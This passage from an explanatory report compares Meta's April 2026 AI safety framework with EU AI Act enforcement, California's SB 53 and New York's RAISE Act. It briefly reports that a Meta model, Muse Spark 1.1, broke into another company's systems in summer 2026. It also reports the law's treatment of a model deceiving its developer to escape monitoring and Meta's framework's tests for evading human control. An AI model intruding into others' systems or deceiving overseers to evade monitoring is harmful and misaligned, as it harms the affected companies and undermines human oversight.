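The last two dates come from a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus, described in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states, gave its final approval on June 29, 2026, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026). The amendments gave Meta no extra time for Muse. While lawmakers were still negotiating, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the delay for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

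Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information and access to a model, order a company to reduce risks, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026) put Meta's revenue at $56.31 billion in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, Meta's annual revenue would be about $225 billion and the maximum fine about $6.8 billion.

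The Commission plans to use these powers sparingly. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice". Its AI Office is also small. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that the office had 145 people, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. A company that designs its own way of complying takes more staff time, because the office can't simply check the company's measures against the Code.

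The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, did not name the companies that received them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more details about their recent safety incidents. A Meta model had also broken into another company's systems that summer, but there is no public sign that the Commission asked Meta similar questions. It may have asked privately, or it may not have seen an effect on Europe.

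No fine or finding against Meta under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models is publicly known, but the Commission could still act on old conduct for years. In October, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) described draft rules under which each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years.

Meta has cooperated with rules that suited it. On July 28, 2026, it announced that it would sign a different EU code, on marking and labeling AI-generated content. Signatories must add signed metadata and an invisible watermark to AI-made images and offer a free tool for detecting them. As PPC Land noted, this was less of a reversal than it seems, because the labeling code does not cover the risks of the models themselves. Reinisch warned that too many labels would overwhelm people and burden providers.

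Other disputes with the Commission have been more hostile. Digital Journal's *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (June 2026) reported that the Commission had ordered Meta to keep WhatsApp open to competitors until an investigation ended. The Commission rejected Meta's argument that technical pressures justified shutting competitors out, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

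On December 3, 2026, the European Commission accused Meta, in a preliminary finding, of failing to assess and reduce scam advertising on Facebook and Instagram, including AI-generated impersonations of public figures (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*). Meta can still reply, and the case concerns its platforms, not its models. But Meta's own framework lists large-scale scams as a catastrophic outcome that its models must not cause, so the company has reason to take the same danger seriously in its advertising business.

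### American state laws and Meta's political spending

The United States has no federal law comparable to the AI Act, so the states legislated first. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Meta argued that the bill would discourage open releases by holding developers responsible for what other people did with their models. LeCun also campaigned against it and called the existential risk that motivated it an illusion. In this case, a Meta leader's skepticism was clearly in line with the company's lobbying. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

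He signed a milder law, SB 53, on September 29, 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) called it the first law of its kind in the country. Since January 1, 2026, large developers have had to publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models and serious incidents, and protect whistleblowers. Meta called SB 53 a positive step toward balanced regulation. Meta gave up little by supporting it, since the law does not forbid the release of any model and mostly requires companies to publish and follow their own rules.

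New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025. The legislature's original version would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The AI Alliance, an industry group that Meta and IBM had launched in 2023, called that version unworkable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after lawmakers agreed to amendments that removed the ban and made the bill similar to SB 53. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

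Meta also tried to influence legislation and state elections. It spent more than $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, on all issues, not only AI. In August and September 2025, it set up two political committees to support state candidates, one in California and one for the rest of the country. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections that year to help candidates friendly to the AI industry.

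Meta's case against separate state AI laws is reasonable up to a point. Fifty different sets of rules would burden every developer, and Congress could write a single, better set. But in 2025 large technology companies, including Meta, lobbied for a ten-year ban on state AI laws before Congress had passed any replacement. The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1.

### SB 53 and the April 2026 framework

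SB 53 and Meta's framework address many of the same subjects. The table compares the law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), with what Meta promised in April 2026.

| Subject | SB 53 | Meta's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later training | At least 10²⁶ operations, including later training, or high ability in a risk area |
| Review | At least once a year, with material changes and reasons published within 30 days | At least every 12 months, with changes and reasons in a "timely" update |
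| Report on a new model | Before or at deployment | "In a timely manner in connection with the deployment" |
| Risks from internal use | Summary to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Summary to authorities "as appropriate" |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report "as appropriate" |
| Whistleblowers | Anonymous channel, monthly updates and protection from retaliation | Anonymous channel with "regular updates" in development, and protection from retaliation |

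Meta's framework covers more models than SB 53, which applies only above a threshold of training compute. Llama 3.1 405B used 38% of that amount, so a developer could train a dangerous model efficiently and stay below the threshold. Meta's ability-based criterion would still cover such a model.

Meta is much vaguer about timing. The legal deadlines bind it anyway, but its framework doesn't state them. This vagueness matters most for new models. Meta dated its full report on Muse Spark almost three weeks after the launch, whereas SB 53 requires a report before or at deployment. This was not necessarily a violation. The law applies only if Meta used more than 10²⁶ operations, and it requires only summaries of the risk assessments, which could have appeared in other material at launch.

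Giving outsiders a model mainly to develop or evaluate it also doesn't count as deployment under the law. Meta could argue that this exception covers its early trials on a small percentage of users, although those people were using an ordinary product.

The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A cyberattack counts if it causes catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a much greater risk of catastrophe. Muse Spark 1.1's break-in during the summer of 2026 caused no known injury and no damage on that scale, so Meta probably had no duty to report it to California. The phrase "as appropriate" could cover more incidents than the law does, but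 it lets Meta decide which ones.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the law protects people who report dangers to regulators or their employer. An engineer at Meta can therefore report a danger without going through Wang. Large developers must share internal reports with their officers and directors every quarter. They do not have to share a report with an officer accused in it, an exception that Meta's framework does not include.

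Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) noted that the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties. The maximum is $1 million per violation, an amount Meta earned in a little over two minutes in early 2026. The publicity of a lawsuit would probably worry Meta more than the fine.

### How far the law explains the revision

The wording of Meta's framework is strong evidence that Meta wrote it with the new rules in mind. The first framework had no computing threshold. The second uses the threshold in California's law and, like the law, counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it. When Meta describes machines that could hurt people, it uses the law's phrase "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision." Its promise on whistleblowers also uses the law's wording, "specific and substantial danger to the public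 health or safety."

Some of the changes to the thresholds also have parallels in SB 53. The law covers a model that would "materially contribute" to a catastrophe, which is close to Meta's new test, "substantially contribute." The law excludes dangerous information that people can already get from sources other than AI models, and Meta's new baseline likewise leaves out general-purpose AI. The risk that Meta added, evading human control, is one of the law's three routes to catastrophe.

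Meta borrowed from the code it had refused to sign. Signatories must reassess their framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think that its adequacy, or their adherence to it, has been "materially undermined." Meta set itself the same test in nearly the same words. Signatories must also explain how they intend a model to behave, much as Meta promised to do in its model spec. The overlap makes sense because Meta has to convince the AI Office that its own method is good enough.

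SB 53 may also help explain why Meta dropped "stop" and "do not release." The law requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes and prohibits materially misleading statements about that compliance. Breaking a promise that was voluntary in 2025 could lead to a lawsuit in 2026, which gives a company a reason to promise less. Meta has not given this as its reason. Any law that enforces whatever a company chooses to write has this drawback, and lawmakers could reduce it by requiring some minimum promises.

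Legal pressure doesn't fully explain Meta's safety commitments. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it sets thresholds, but not to publish a passing score for honesty or a limit on harmful actions by agents. Meta chose those tests and numbers itself. It could also have met the duty to address loss of control with a few vague paragraphs, but it designed two stages of testing. The people who wrote that part probably took the danger seriously, or at least expected knowledgeable readers to check their work.

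The timing also doesn't show whether the law or the change in Meta's AI leadership led to the new framework. It came three months after SB 53 took effect, but the launch of Muse Spark was also an obvious occasion to publish one. The wording borrowed from the law is better evidence of its influence, which is clearest in the computing threshold, the internal-use summaries and the whistleblower protections. California now requires a framework from any large company that trains a model above the threshold, whatever its leaders think of AI risk, so publishing one is no longer good evidence of their views.
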